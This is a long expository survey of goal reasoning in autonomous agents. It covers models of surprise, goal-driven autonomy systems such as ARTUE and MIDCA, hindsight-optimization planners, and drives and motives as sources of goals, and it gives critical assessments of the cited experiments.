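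However, Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. If a caretaker has locked the door but the robot considers only "faulty" and "sound", two failed pushes raise its belief in a fault to 0.994. Its surprise fades as it becomes confident in the wrong explanation. The classical planner has a cruder version of the same problem. It gives its predicted outcome a probability of 1 and everything else 0, so all discrepancies are equally improbable and the agent can't rank them.

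### Cognitive models of surprise

People don't seem to be surprised by improbability as such. Someone draws a ticket in a large lottery and the winning number is 48,213, which was extremely unlikely, but nobody gasps. Luís Macedo and Amílcar Cardoso, who build artificial agents based on psychological theories of surprise, account for this by comparing what happened with what the agent considered most likely. In a 2004 paper with the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, they compared several formulas with people's ratings of surprise at the results of elections and sports matches, and favoured

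S(e) = log₂ (1 + P(m) − P(e)),

where m is the most probable of the alternatives. Surprise is zero if the likeliest outcome occurs and reaches its maximum of 1 if the agent was certain of something else. The sticking door scores log₂ (1 + 0.902 − 0.098), or about 0.85. The lottery number and the frame of noise both score zero, since no alternative was more probable. This agrees with Bayesian surprise about the noise, but for a different reason, because the formula doesn't involve learning at all. A sound door that sticks would surprise this agent just as much if it already knew everything there was to know about the door.

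*The Cognitive Structure of Surprise* (Lorini and Castelfranchi, 2007) distinguishes two main kinds of surprise by how they arise. Mismatch-based surprise occurs when an agent is actively checking a prediction and observes something incompatible with it, as when a robot tests whether a door is open and finds it locked. Astonishment occurs when the agent had made no such prediction. A robot that comes across a piano in the hall, having predicted nothing about pianos, is astonished in this sense because it tries to fit the piano in with its other beliefs and finds it implausible.

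This exposes a limit of expectations that come from plans. They produce surprise through mismatches, but the piano violates none of these expectations unless it blocks the robot's way or the model already has a variable for it. To recognize that the piano is odd, the agent needs background knowledge about what halls usually contain. Lorini and Castelfranchi also suggest that an agent can use surprise as the signal to reconsider its beliefs, since an agent with limited time can't reconsider them all after every observation.

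### When a surprise is a problem

Reconsidering a belief doesn't mean that the agent has to act. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, give the example of a student whose neighbours unexpectedly play loud music. This is a problem if she is preparing for an exam, but not if she is doing her laundry. They call any discrepancy an anomaly, and count an anomaly d as a problem only if it meets these conditions:

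- The agent observes d and did not expect it.
- d restricts a goal on the agent's agenda, meaning that no plan can achieve the goal without getting rid of d.
- The agent has an explanation that traces d to a root cause, and that cause was not one of its own goals.

By this definition, a locked fire door is not a problem for a robot that can reach room 2 through the hall. The robot needs a new plan, but not a new goal of unlocking the door. The condition is very strict, though. Even a detour that takes all day would count as a plan, so the locked door would still not count as a problem.

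Kondrakunta and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. The vehicle expects mines in two areas, both inside a shipping lane. On its way there, it finds a mine outside the lane, a harmless anomaly because no ship will pass it. Later it finds another inside the lane, between the two areas. It classifies this mine as a problem and forms a goal to remove it.

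The second mine does not quite fit the definition. The vehicle's listed goals are to clear the two areas and return home, and it can achieve them without touching a mine that lies between the areas. The mine threatens the ships, so it restricts a goal on the agenda only if the agenda also includes safe passage for them. In practice, the vehicle classified mines by matching them against a library of explanations that the researchers had written by hand, and a match required the mine to be in the lane.

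The experiment compared this selective agent with an eager one that cleared every unexpected mine and a baseline agent that ignored them all. Six ships set out between 0 and 2 simulated seconds after the vehicle, and the score was the number that crossed safely, averaged over ten runs per scenario. With no delay, few ships survived under any agent. With delays of half a second to a second, the selective agent did slightly better than the eager one on average, and saved two more ships where mines were dense. Once the delay reached 1.5 seconds, every agent had time to finish its intended work, so longer delays made no difference.

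In a second simulation, the agents ran an institution with a limited budget. Each new policy could provoke a disagreement with employees, which the agent could pay to settle or ignore at some damage to the institution's reputation. The eager agent settled every disagreement and was slightly ahead between about 50 and 120 policies, but it ran out of money at around 140. Its reputation then fell while the selective agent's was still rising. The selective agent ignored disagreements with an intensity below 35 out of 100, the same threshold at which the simulation began to impose much heavier penalties. Both experiments therefore show that ignoring harmless anomalies saves scarce resources if the agent can already tell which ones are harmless. They don't show that an agent could learn to identify them itself, and Kondrakunta and colleagues accept that an agent with unlimited resources would not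 need to.

The definition works less well for threats that the agent expected. Suppose the caretaker announces in the morning that he will lock room 2 at six, and the robot adds this to its model. At six the door is locked, as expected. The robot still has a parcel for room 2 and no other way in, but there is no discrepancy, so by this definition there is no problem. Treating the announcement as the unexpected event doesn't solve this, because in the morning the door was open and the robot had plenty of time, so the announcement didn't rule out any of its goals. The conflict developed during the day as other deliveries took longer than usual, though each stayed within the expected range. To detect it, the robot would have to keep projecting its plans forward and comparing the results with its goals, even when all its observations match its predictions.

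## From a surprising event to a new goal

An agent that detects a discrepancy must decide how to respond. Sometimes a new plan is enough, but sometimes the agent needs a new goal. Goal-driven autonomy is a model of how an agent can get from a discrepancy to a new goal. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced it in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, along with ARTUE, an agent that implements it.

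### The four steps

The model adds a controller to an ordinary planner, which returns each plan together with its expectations. The controller passes the plan's actions on for execution, observes the results and goes through four steps. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) specify the input and output of each step in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*:

| Step | Input | Output |
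|---|---|---|
| Detect a discrepancy | Observed state s, expectation x | Discrepancy d, or nothing |
| Explain it | s and d | Explanation e, a hypothesis about what caused d |
| Formulate a goal | s, d and e | New goal g |
| Manage the goals | g and the set of pending goals | Updated set, and the goal g′ to plan for next |

Dannenhauer and colleagues give the example of a naval convoy delivering equipment when one of its escorts detects an unknown vessel. In a version with a few invented details, the agent in command expects the convoy to be halfway along its route with no other ships nearby. The observed state includes another ship, so the first step produces the discrepancy "unknown vessel ahead". An agent with only immediate expectations might miss the discrepancy.

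The agent then looks for a cause. Suppose the vessel is heading for the convoy and doesn't answer the radio. It could be a hostile ship or a fishing boat with a broken radio. The explanation e is the hypothesis that best fits what the agent knows. If both fit equally well, e may leave both open.

Different explanations call for different goals. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention that the agent could abort the mission and send the ships back to port, or hold the convoy and send escorts to identify the vessel. Returning to port makes sense if the vessel is probably hostile, while sending escorts makes sense if the agent doesn't know. Sending escorts serves what Aha calls a knowledge goal, which is a goal of learning something about the world. If the agent is confident that the vessel is a fishing boat, it may not need a new goal at all.

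Suppose the agent forms the goal of identifying the vessel. It now has two pending goals and must choose between them. It puts the delivery goal on hold and gives the new goal to the planner, which returns a plan with new expectations. If the escorts find that the vessel is a fishing boat, the delivery goal is still pending and the convoy can sail on. If the agent had decided to return to port instead, it would have deleted the delivery goal.

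Agents choose which goal to pursue in different ways. Dannenhauer and colleagues report that ICARUS, a cognitive architecture, gives each goal a priority from 0 to 10, while MIDCA uses the ratio of a goal's expected benefit to its expected cost. Their own agent pursues whichever goal it is closest to achieving.

A planner on its own would have continued with the delivery. Aha describes Michael Cox's compact notation for the difference. A function β takes the current state and goal and returns a goal, β(s, g) → g′, which may be the same one. For a classical planner, β always returns g. An agent with goal-driven autonomy can also keep g and ask only for a new plan, so the model includes ordinary replanning as a special case. The model works with any planner and does not prescribe an algorithm for any of the four steps, so two agents that follow it may have little in common beyond the order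 of the steps.

### ARTUE

ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) commands ships in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that US Navy officers use to practise anti-submarine warfare. ARTUE cannot see much of what matters there, and storms, accidents and enemies can disrupt its plans.

ARTUE's hierarchical planner, SHOP2, accepts tasks instead of goals, so the designers had to pair every goal with a task that achieves it. ARTUE detects discrepancies by taking the difference between the set of facts it expected and the set it observed.

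ARTUE then explains the difference between what it expected and what it observed by making assumptions about things it can't observe. It uses an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that tracks which conclusions depend on which assumptions. For example, suppose a ship takes damage and no enemy is in sight. A hidden submarine nearby would account for the damage, so ARTUE considers it a possible explanation.

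Experts wrote the rules, called principles, that turn explanations into goals. Each principle describes a type of situation and the goal to form in it. The situation can include ARTUE's assumptions, so ARTUE can form a goal in response to a submarine that nobody has seen. Each principle also gives its goal an intensity, a fixed number for the goal's importance, which ARTUE uses to rank its pending goals.

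McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, summarise the three scenarios in which Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE:

- In Scouting, the initial goal is to identify nearby ships. A submarine then attacks without warning, which adds the goal of identifying and destroying it.
- In Iceberg, the initial goal is to transport cargo. Lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm develops, which adds the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship.
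- In SubHunt, the goal is to find and destroy a submarine while clearing the mines it lays.

Molineaux and colleagues conclude that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary. In follow-up tests in the Navy simulator and a strategy game, ARTUE also outperformed both an agent that planned only once and one that kept replanning for its original goal. The most successful behaviour in those scenarios involved responding to things the agent could not observe, which helps explain why replanning was not enough.

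The tests with components removed are weaker evidence than the word "necessary" suggests. McKenney and Ruml compare them to taking the carburettor out of a petrol engine, which stops the engine even though engines with fuel injection run without one. The tests show that ARTUE needs its parts, but not that an agent of a different design would, and McKenney and Ruml argue that a good enough planner can do without them. ARTUE also can't respond to a situation for which it has no principle, so its scores depend partly on how well the experts had anticipated the events in the scenarios.

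### Learning which goal to choose

Powell and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with T-ARTUE, a trainable version that learns from an expert which goals to form. It stores cases that each pair a situation (the state, the discrepancy and the explanation) with a goal and its intensity. When something unexpected happens, T-ARTUE retrieves the most similar case and adopts its goal. The less similar the case is, the more likely T-ARTUE is to ask the expert instead.

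It is difficult to work out which features of a situation matter. T-ARTUE describes each situation with 40 to 70 facts, but one to five of them are usually enough to identify the right goal. Suppose the expert advises it to take shelter when a storm approaches. In the next storm every ship and helicopter is in a different place, so T-ARTUE doesn't recognise the situation and asks again. Once it has several cases with the same goal, it looks for facts that occur in at least three of them and proposes a rule, such as seeking shelter whenever there are signs of a storm. The expert can confirm or reject the rule and also criticise T-ARTUE's choices after each trial.

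In the experiments, automated programs answered T-ARTUE's questions in place of the expert. T-ARTUE trained for 30 trials on each of two scenarios, SubHunt and Iceberg. It reached 90 percent of the original ARTUE's performance after 5 trials in SubHunt and 15 in Iceberg. Over all 30 trials, it asked an average of 26.9 questions in SubHunt and 11.2 in Iceberg, where nearly all the questions came in the first ten trials.

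When the expert gave no criticism after trials, T-ARTUE sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made an early wrong assumption that asking questions could not correct. An agent that asks when a situation looks unfamiliar has little reason to ask if it has learned the wrong lesson from a familiar one. T-ARTUE also learns only which goal to choose, so its designers must still supply the knowledge it uses to construct explanations.

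### The arsonist experiment

*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* (Paisner, Cox and colleagues, 2014) describes a small experiment with MIDCA that shows more clearly how an explanation can lead to a better goal. The experiment involves only MIDCA's processing cycle for the world.

The agent builds toy houses in a simulated world. Each house is a tower of square blocks with a triangular block as its roof, and a completed house earns one point for every block that is not on fire. An arsonist has a 40 percent chance of starting a fire at each time step. The agent sees the burning blocks but not the arsonist. It can extinguish a block, and it can apprehend the arsonist, after which no more fires start.

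Paisner and colleagues compared three agents over 1,000 time steps. The builder had a fixed list of construction goals and ignored fires. The firefighter had learned from labelled examples when to form a goal to build and when to form one to extinguish a block. Four examples were enough for it to learn about fires. The investigator used the same learned knowledge for building and also had a program, XPLAIN, that explained unusual events.

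XPLAIN treats a burning block as worth explaining and retrieves a stored pattern of causes. In this pattern, a criminal uses an ignition device to light an object, which becomes hot and burns. The agent then looks for a cause it can remove, which could be the ignition device or the criminal. It chooses the criminal, so its new goal is to apprehend the arsonist.

A different explanation would have produced a different goal. Paisner and colleagues point out that one could also explain the fire scientifically, by the presence of heat, fuel and oxygen. Removing the oxygen would put out this fire but not prevent the next one. Both explanations are true, but only the one that includes the arsonist leads to the goal of preventing more fires.

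The investigator scored 584 and the firefighter 367. The percentages that Paisner and colleagues report imply a score of about 238 for the builder. The builder completed the most towers, but most of them were burning. The firefighter completed fewer because it kept stopping to put out fires. The investigator spent some time catching the arsonist and then built nearly as many towers as the builder, and its blocks burned for a combined total of only 2 time steps over the whole run.

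MIDCA's developers repeated the comparison in 2016, varying the probability of fire from 0 to 0.9. As fires become more likely, the firefighter's score approaches the builder's, presumably because the firefighter spends more of its actions putting out fires. The investigator's score is close to perfect because it has to catch the arsonist only once.

But the researchers gave the investigator the pattern that links fires to arsonists, and they designed a world in which an arsonist started every fire. A firefighter with a simple rule to catch the arsonist whenever a block burned would probably have done just as well. The experiment therefore shows that removing a cause can be much better than repeatedly dealing with its effects, but not that an agent can discover the cause for itself. Paisner and colleagues accept that the example is too simple to generalise easily.

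The investigator also didn't weigh any evidence for arson. Paisner and colleagues sensibly suggest that a second fire soon after the first might justify an investigation, but XPLAIN hypothesizes an arsonist as soon as a block burns. In a world where fires have other causes, such as poor safety conditions, an agent would need to consider those too. Since goal-driven autonomy leaves the choice of algorithm open, a designer could use a language model to suggest causes instead of writing a pattern for each, though the agent would still have to find out which suggestion was right.

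### When the explanation is wrong or missing

Suppose faulty wiring causes the fires, but the agent still blames an arsonist. It has a suspect locked up, and the plan succeeds because that was its expected effect. Then another block catches fire. The agent can recognise its mistake only if it also expected the fires to stop. That expectation comes from the explanation, not the plan, so an agent that takes its expectations only from its planner won't have it. It may treat the new fire as a separate event and look for another arsonist.

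An explanation doesn't always have to be exactly right, however. In the editorial *Special Issue on Goal Reasoning*, Roberts, Borrajo and colleagues (2018) describe a proof by Task, Wilson and colleagues that it is unimportant for an agent to know the true explanation. Narrowing down the possible explanations can guide it toward more reasonable actions. If one of the convoy's ships is damaged, the cause might be a submarine or a mine. The agent may not need to know which, because leaving the area is a reasonable response to both. It would need to know if it had to choose between hunting a submarine and clearing mines.

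If the agent has no explanation, the result depends on its design. ARTUE may find no principle that applies, in which case it keeps its current goals and forms no new one. The convoy commander can instead make finding an explanation its goal, which is safer if the escorts can investigate without much risk. An agent with a meta-level can also try to learn what it was missing.

Some agents can revise the beliefs that made an event surprising. Aha describes a method that searches for plausible explanations by changing the agent's assumptions about the initial state or about how other agents behave. The agent can learn from these changes and interpret similar events correctly in future. In tests of a related agent, DHAgent, the full version achieved its goals significantly more often than a version that couldn't generate explanations. DHAgent's explanations reveal hidden facts about the world,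 which its planner uses to make better predictions, so explanations can be valuable even when the agent's goal stays the same.

Other agents choose a new goal without explaining the mismatch. Paisner and colleagues mention one from 2010 that used two collections of cases. One supplied the expectations for each goal, and the other supplied a new goal for each type of mismatch. The agent outperformed both a rule-based agent with goal-driven autonomy and an agent without goal-driven autonomy. Linking mismatches directly to goals works well if the same goal is right every time a given mismatch occurs, but less well for fires, which look the same whether an arsonist or bad wiring caused them.

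### Air combat

The Tactical Battle Manager, an agent from 2017, uses a mixture of these methods to control an unmanned aircraft in simulated combat. The opposing aircraft start hundreds of kilometres apart and carry missiles with a range of about 50 kilometres, so the agent has time to plan but often can't see what its opponents are doing. Its mission briefing may also be wrong about them.

To interpret an opponent's movements, the agent first works out which aircraft the opponent is targeting. An attacker tends to keep its target in front of it, and a fleeing aircraft tends to keep its pursuer behind it. The agent therefore measures the opponent's angle to each aircraft over time and picks the one for which the angle varies least. It then uses the angle, speed and altitude to classify the opponent as attacking or evading. For example, an opponent that faces its target and flies fast at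 high altitude is probably attacking.

This classification largely takes the place of an explanation, because the agent responds to what the opponent seems to be trying to do. Suppose an enemy aircraft that was ignoring the agent turns to attack it. The agent changes its goal if the enemy is closer than a set distance, and otherwise ignores the discrepancy for now. The new goal depends on priorities in the mission briefing, which might rank an attack on one particular opponent above everything else.

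The agent has seven discrepancy detectors. One detects opportunities rather than problems, such as an opponent that has become separated from its squadron. Two others check whether the aircraft is running low on fuel or out of ammunition. These checks can reveal a problem even when nothing surprising has happened, because fuel can run low exactly as predicted. The agent also periodically re-evaluates whether its plan will still achieve the goal.

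In simulated missions, the Tactical Battle Manager significantly outperformed an agent that followed a script written by experts, and it performed best with all its components. But experts also wrote its plan templates and its rules for changing goals and classifying opponents. The results suggest that this was a better way to use expert knowledge than a script, but they don't show that the agent could manage without that knowledge. Roberts and colleagues also mention a study in which the agent's approach to detecting and responding to discrepancies improved mission success over a baseline.

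### Tests outside simulation

All the experiments described so far took place in simulation. Underwater vehicles are a natural choice for a real-world test because they may be out of contact with their operators for weeks, unable to ask for instructions if an unexpected event makes the original goal pointless or dangerous. Aha lists fishing nets, mines, currents, marine life and other vessels among the things such a vehicle may have to deal with, and its sonar often gives only a poor picture of them.

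Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) tested an agent with goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle at sea. In their scenario, the vehicle is carrying out a survey when it unexpectedly detects a surface vessel that may be hostile. The agent appeared to reason successfully about this situation with the limited computing power on board. According to a later paper in the *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop*, the researchers had combined their goal-reasoning model with MOOS-IvP, an existing software framework for autonomous vehicles. This let them add the ability to change goals without building a complete control system.

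Roberts and colleagues, who edited the journal issue that published the study, knew of no earlier use of this approach on an underwater vehicle. Wilson and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covers only one type of encounter. The study is good evidence that goal-driven autonomy can run on a real vehicle, but much weaker evidence that it makes long missions more successful.

Other projects had not got as far. Aha mentions an agent that manages the power used by an underwater vehicle's processor. Its developers had tested the agent only in simulation but planned tests in water. As of 2021, another group had run goal-driven autonomy only in simulation and used a different method to control its real underwater vehicles. MIDCA's developers connected their architecture to Baxter, a humanoid robot, but ran the arsonist experiment in a simulator.

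## Whether goals need a reasoner of their own

ARTUE and its successors choose goals in one component and plan for them in another. The argument for this division has four steps:

1. An open world, in which the agent does not know every relevant object in advance, produces events that no plan foresaw.
2. Some of these events make the current goal the wrong one.
3. A planner takes its goal as given, so it cannot correct the mistake.
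4. The agent therefore needs a separate component that chooses goals.

Most researchers would agree that some surprises should change an agent's goal, but they disagree about whether a planner has to take its goal as given. A classical planner assumes that its goal is static. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* (Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, 2022) treats this assumption as the dividing line between planning and goal reasoning.

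A planner can choose what to pursue by minimising cost, without being given each goal. Suppose a ship's planner assigns a high cost to being caught in a storm and a low cost to sailing to shelter. Once a storm becomes likely, it will head for shelter, even though nobody gave it that goal. Its objective is still to minimise cost, but the conditions worth bringing about have changed. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) uses planners of this kind to argue that a separate goal reasoner is unnecessary, and McKenney and Ruml extend the argument.

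### Hindsight optimization

Their agents have costs, a set of beliefs about what they can't see, and a planning method called hindsight optimization. The beliefs can be a collection of possible states of the world, from which the agent discards any that its observations rule out. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws N complete worlds from its beliefs. Each one fixes everything the agent can't see, and also how later chance events will turn out.
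2. It tries each available action a in each sampled world wᵢ and records the immediate cost c(a, wᵢ) and the resulting state wᵢ′.
3. From each resulting state, an ordinary planner finds the cheapest way to continue for H more steps. H is the planning horizon.
4. The agent averages the totals for each action: Q(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [c(a, wᵢ) + planCost(wᵢ′, H)].
5. It takes the action with the lowest average, observes what happens, updates its beliefs and starts again.

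Suppose a Navy ship is guarding one cargo ship to the east and another to the west. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and each hit on a cargo ship carries a penalty of 20. The agent samples three possible worlds. In two of them, a submarine is about to hit the eastern ship, and in the third it is about to hit the western one. The Navy ship can prevent a hit only by moving toward the threatened ship now.

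| Action | World 1 (east) | World 2 (east) | World 3 (west) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move east | 1 | 1 | 21 | 7.67 |
| Move west | 21 | 21 | 1 | 14.33 |
| Stay | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent moves east, as if it had the goal of protecting the eastern ship. If it then sees something that rules out the first two worlds, the averages change and it may turn west. In McKenney and Ruml's view, the beliefs take the place of detecting and explaining discrepancies, and the costs take the place of forming and ranking goals.

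Hindsight optimization has a known bias toward underestimating cost. Ideally, the agent would find the plan with the lowest expected cost, min E[cost]. The method instead finds the best plan for each sampled world and averages their costs, which gives E[min cost]. This average is never higher than the true minimum and is often lower, because each plan relies on knowledge the agent won't have when it acts.

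Suppose the delivery robot's recipient is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. The robot can ask at the front desk, which takes one minute, or go straight to a room. The right room is three minutes away, and trying the wrong one first adds six minutes. The planner plans for each sampled world as if the right room were known, so it estimates three minutes for going straight to a room and four for asking first. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and its trip takes six minutes on average.

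Engineers first used the method for scheduling and computer networks. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, applied it to planning with uncertain outcomes, where it outperformed several other planners on many problems, though they give examples where it goes wrong. More samples don't remove the bias, and Paredes and Ruml acknowledge that even infinitely many would not guarantee the best action.

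### Harvester World

Paredes and Ruml built Harvester World to reproduce three scenarios from a strategy game in which goal-driven autonomy had outperformed replanning. A harvester collects food on a grid and brings it to a base while an enemy hunts it. The agent can see the enemy only from one square away. It also controls a defender that drives the enemy off. The agent gains 50 points for each delivery, and loses 1 for each move and 10 for sharing a square with the enemy.

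In the first scenario, the harvester set out along a line of squares for food at position 7, found food at position 4 and took that back to the base instead. In the second, the agent sent the defender along with the harvester before it had seen any enemy. In the third, the agent tried to reach food in a corner, discovered that obstacles blocked every route, and went for other food. The planner dropped the goal of reaching the corner because no plan for getting there could gain anything, so it didn't need a separate rule for dropping goals.

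These are demonstrations more than tests. The first and third scenarios had one map each, the second had ten, and the agent wasn't compared with any other. It also knew exactly how the enemy would move. To save time, its planner considered only a few large steps, such as taking the harvester to a particular piece of food. The designers chose these steps, which look much like a hand-written list of goals. Paredes and Ruml accept that the planner can be seen as reasoning about goals, and claim only that this doesn't require a separate component.

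### Navy Defense

McKenney and Ruml's experiment is larger, and its planner uses only single moves. The agent commands a Navy ship on a 7-by-7 grid, where four cargo ships follow fixed rectangular routes and one to three submarines hunt them. The Navy ship can detect and damage submarines only within one square. The agent knows the maximum number of submarines but not the actual number. A first hit damages a vessel and a second destroys it.

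| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Navy ship moves | 1 |
| Navy ship hit but not destroyed | 10 |
| Navy ship destroyed | 40 |
| Cargo ship hit but not destroyed | 20 |
| Cargo ship destroyed | 80 |

Sinking a submarine earns nothing. The agent sampled 30 worlds for each decision and used a horizon of five steps. McKenney and Ruml compared it with these strategies:

- Static never moves, and Random moves at random.
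- Patrol sails in a rectangle, clockwise in one version and anticlockwise in the other.
- Reactive does the same until a submarine attacks a nearby cargo ship, then moves to protect that ship and patrols from there.
- Paranoid uses hindsight optimization but never updates its beliefs.
- Omniscient uses the same planner but can see every submarine.

Each strategy ran for 30 time steps in 200 random worlds, with three trials per world. The hindsight agent had a lower average cost than every other strategy except Omniscient, which was an upper bound on performance. Paranoid also did much better than Reactive. Since Paranoid learns nothing from what it observes, its advantage came from planning for submarines that might be there, not from responding to surprises.

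The hindsight agent also patrolled, although nobody had programmed it to. Submarines avoid the Navy ship's sonar, so keeping the ship near a cargo route can keep them away, and moving it is a small loss compared with a hit. In another recorded run, the agent began by believing there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the loss from moving. When submarines attacked two cargo ships at once, it had to revise both its beliefs and its goals.

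McKenney and Ruml conclude that their approach works just as well as goal-driven autonomy, but they didn't test it against an agent that uses goal-driven autonomy. The rivals Patrol and Reactive resemble the agents that ARTUE had beaten. Beating similar weak opponents in different worlds doesn't show that the two approaches are equally good. Navy Defense also pauses while the agent thinks, whereas time in ARTUE's simulator is continuous.

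### Costs against rules

McKenney and Ruml object that ARTUE's principles are written by hand, but someone also had to choose the costs in Navy Defense and write the model of how submarines move. The costs do cover a wider range of situations than the principles. They imply, for example, that the Navy ship should sacrifice itself to save a cargo ship if only one time step remains, whereas ARTUE might need a separate principle for that case. A planner also accounts for how hard each outcome currently is to achieve, but ARTUE's intensities are fixed, so a rescue has the same intensity whether it would take five minutes or five hours.

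On the other hand, the effects of a wrong number can be hard to foresee. If the penalty for a move were 25 instead of 1, the Navy ship would stay where it was and let a submarine damage a cargo ship, unless it expected worse to follow. By contrast, an expert reading a list of rules would probably notice a rule to ignore attacks.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues defend goal reasoning with an example that involves no uncertainty. In an adventure game, the player can see everything relevant and every action has a predictable result, but a character may ask the player to fetch an object. They propose rules that add and delete goals the way actions add and delete facts, so the request produces a new goal. A cost-based planner could also handle the request if its model included the character's wish and a reward for fulfilling it. Both designs require someone to anticipate that characters make requests.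 Cardona-Rivera and colleagues leave open whether every problem of this kind can be turned into a planning problem, and concede that nobody yet knows which features of a problem call for goal-driven autonomy.

Some systems combine the two approaches. *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* describes a planner that weighs the rewards of optional goals against their costs and accepts new goals while the robot is working. A goal-reasoning model in the *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop* uses utility to compare whole sequences of goals for underwater vehicles. According to Aha, the Tactical Battle Manager simulates each candidate plan and scores how well it would satisfy a weighted set of desires, such as keeping the aircraft safe.

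Tests of the Tactical Battle Manager also partly address the complaint that removing a component proves little, because they replaced components with simpler versions that still worked. The full agent won 127 and lost 50 of 200 simulated battles against a version with every component simplified. Better components clearly helped, but the tests again included no cost-minimising planner for comparison.

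### The expense of sampling

The agent in Navy Defense has up to five actions at each step. With 30 sampled worlds and five further steps, it would have to consider up to 5 × 30 × 5⁵ = 468,750 sequences per decision without shortcuts. Each additional step multiplies the number by five. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues call the method "computationally very expensive" and propose ways to speed it up in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*.

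Robots can sometimes plan in large worlds, however. In *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, Kiesel, Burns and colleagues (2013) simulated a robot that searches a damaged building for injured people and has to return by a deadline. There were about 10⁵² possible floor plans, but the robot sampled only 256 worlds at a time, and its slowest decision in each run took 2.7 seconds on average. Hindsight optimization did better than a hand-written search routine when the robot knew which part of the building was likely to contain victims, and slightly worse when victims were equally likely to be anywhere. Kiesel and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot, which returned before the deadline in every trial.

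Sampling can miss rare dangers. If an event has a 1 percent probability, a set of 30 samples will miss it about 74 percent of the time. The planner also ignores anything beyond its horizon. Paredes and Ruml gave their harvester a horizon of 20 steps on a line of ten squares, which was enough for the 18-move trip to the far end and back. With a horizon of eight, the planner would have given no value to food five squares away.

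An explicit goal, such as fetching that food, can keep an agent on course without a full search of the future at every step. Paredes and Ruml accept that a single planner would not perform well on very large problems, such as directing an emergency response. They suggest several levels of planning, where a high-level planner chooses steps like "rescue survivors" and a lower-level planner treats each step as a goal. The high-level planner would then be choosing goals, so part of the disagreement is about what to call it. The rest is about whether an agent should choose its goals by planning or by rules.

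### Events outside the model

A sampler can produce only the kinds of world that its model allows. If the model contains no storms, no sampled world will have one, however dangerous a storm would be. McKenney and Ruml gave their agent a slightly wrong model, which assumed that a submarine picks a cargo ship at random and hunts it until the ship sinks. The real submarines switched to whichever ship they could intercept soonest. The agent still did well, but its model was right about the most important thing, that submarines hunt cargo ships.

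Goal-driven autonomy doesn't solve this problem either, because an agent has to learn what has changed before it can choose a suitable goal or estimate a cost. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) work on methods for recognising a change in how the world works and characterising it from a few observations. In *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested agents in Minecraft-like worlds with novelties that the development team had not seen, and found that the agents could still complete tasks efficiently. Either side of the dispute could use such methods.

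### Goals that people can read

A person supervising an underwater vehicle can understand and forbid the goal "retreat to the safe point". A table of average costs is harder to interpret, and changing one number may alter the vehicle's behaviour in many situations. Aha argues that operators need to see how an agent makes decisions if it can change its own goals. He cites a study in which an interface showing a goal-reasoning agent's models and reasoning increased operators' situational awareness and their trust in the agent, though greater trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy.

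Designers can also make planners easier to follow. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet) proposes a framework in which an agent chooses its actions partly for the information they give an observer with a limited view. A hindsight agent could also summarise its sampled plans, for example by reporting that the best plan protects the eastern ship in 24 of 30 worlds. But the operator still couldn't delete "protect the eastern ship" from a list, because the agent doesn't store it as a goal.

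### A comparison that would decide the matter

Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving the same tasks, world model and time per decision to an agent with goal-driven autonomy and to a cost-minimising planner. They should also test a third agent that adds a separate goal reasoner to the same planner, since otherwise one approach might win only by having the better planner. The test worlds would have to grow until the planner ran short of time, and they would have to include some events that none of the developers knew about in advance. Researchers could also record how long experts spent writing rules or setting costs, and how well operators could predict and redirect each agent.

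If the planner alone kept up in the largest worlds, the main remaining reason for a separate goal reasoner would be that people can read and edit its goals. If the planner fell behind and a goal reasoner helped, the goal reasoner would be worth having because it saves computation, even though a planner can in principle choose what to pursue.

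## Drives and motives as sources of goals

A delivery robot finishes its round and starts to explore a wing of the building it has never visited. Its battery drains exactly as its model predicts. If the robot forms goals only in response to discrepancies between what it expects and what it observes, it never forms the goal of recharging, and it stops in a corridor when the battery runs out. To avoid this, it has to track its charge even when nothing surprising happens.

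A drive is a lasting internal need that varies in strength and can produce goals. The robot's energy drive gets stronger as the battery empties and eventually produces the goal of having a full battery. The robot can drop that goal once it is achieved, but the drive remains and will produce a similar goal later. A motive is a goal that the agent may or may not adopt, together with some measure of its importance. Many researchers use the word more loosely and call drives motives or motivations. A reward, such as one point for each new room on the robot's map, is a score that the robot can learn from without storing any goals.

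Like a drive, a maintenance goal, such as keeping the battery above 20 percent, can prompt a robot to recharge. But the robot either satisfies the goal or violates it, so at 21 percent it has no reason to use a charger it passes. A drive has a strength, so the agent can weigh it against other needs before the battery gets too low.

In *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011), Hawes separates three problems: how to represent an agent's needs, how to generate particular goals from them, and how to select which goals to act on. Hawes points out that far more research has dealt with how agents achieve goals they already have.

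### Need and opportunity in CLARION

Ron Sun's cognitive architecture CLARION includes a solution to each of these problems. Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, calculate the strength of a drive d as

ds_d = stimulus_d × deficit_d.

The deficit is the agent's internal need or inclination. The stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to that need, so it is high when the agent has an opportunity to satisfy the need.

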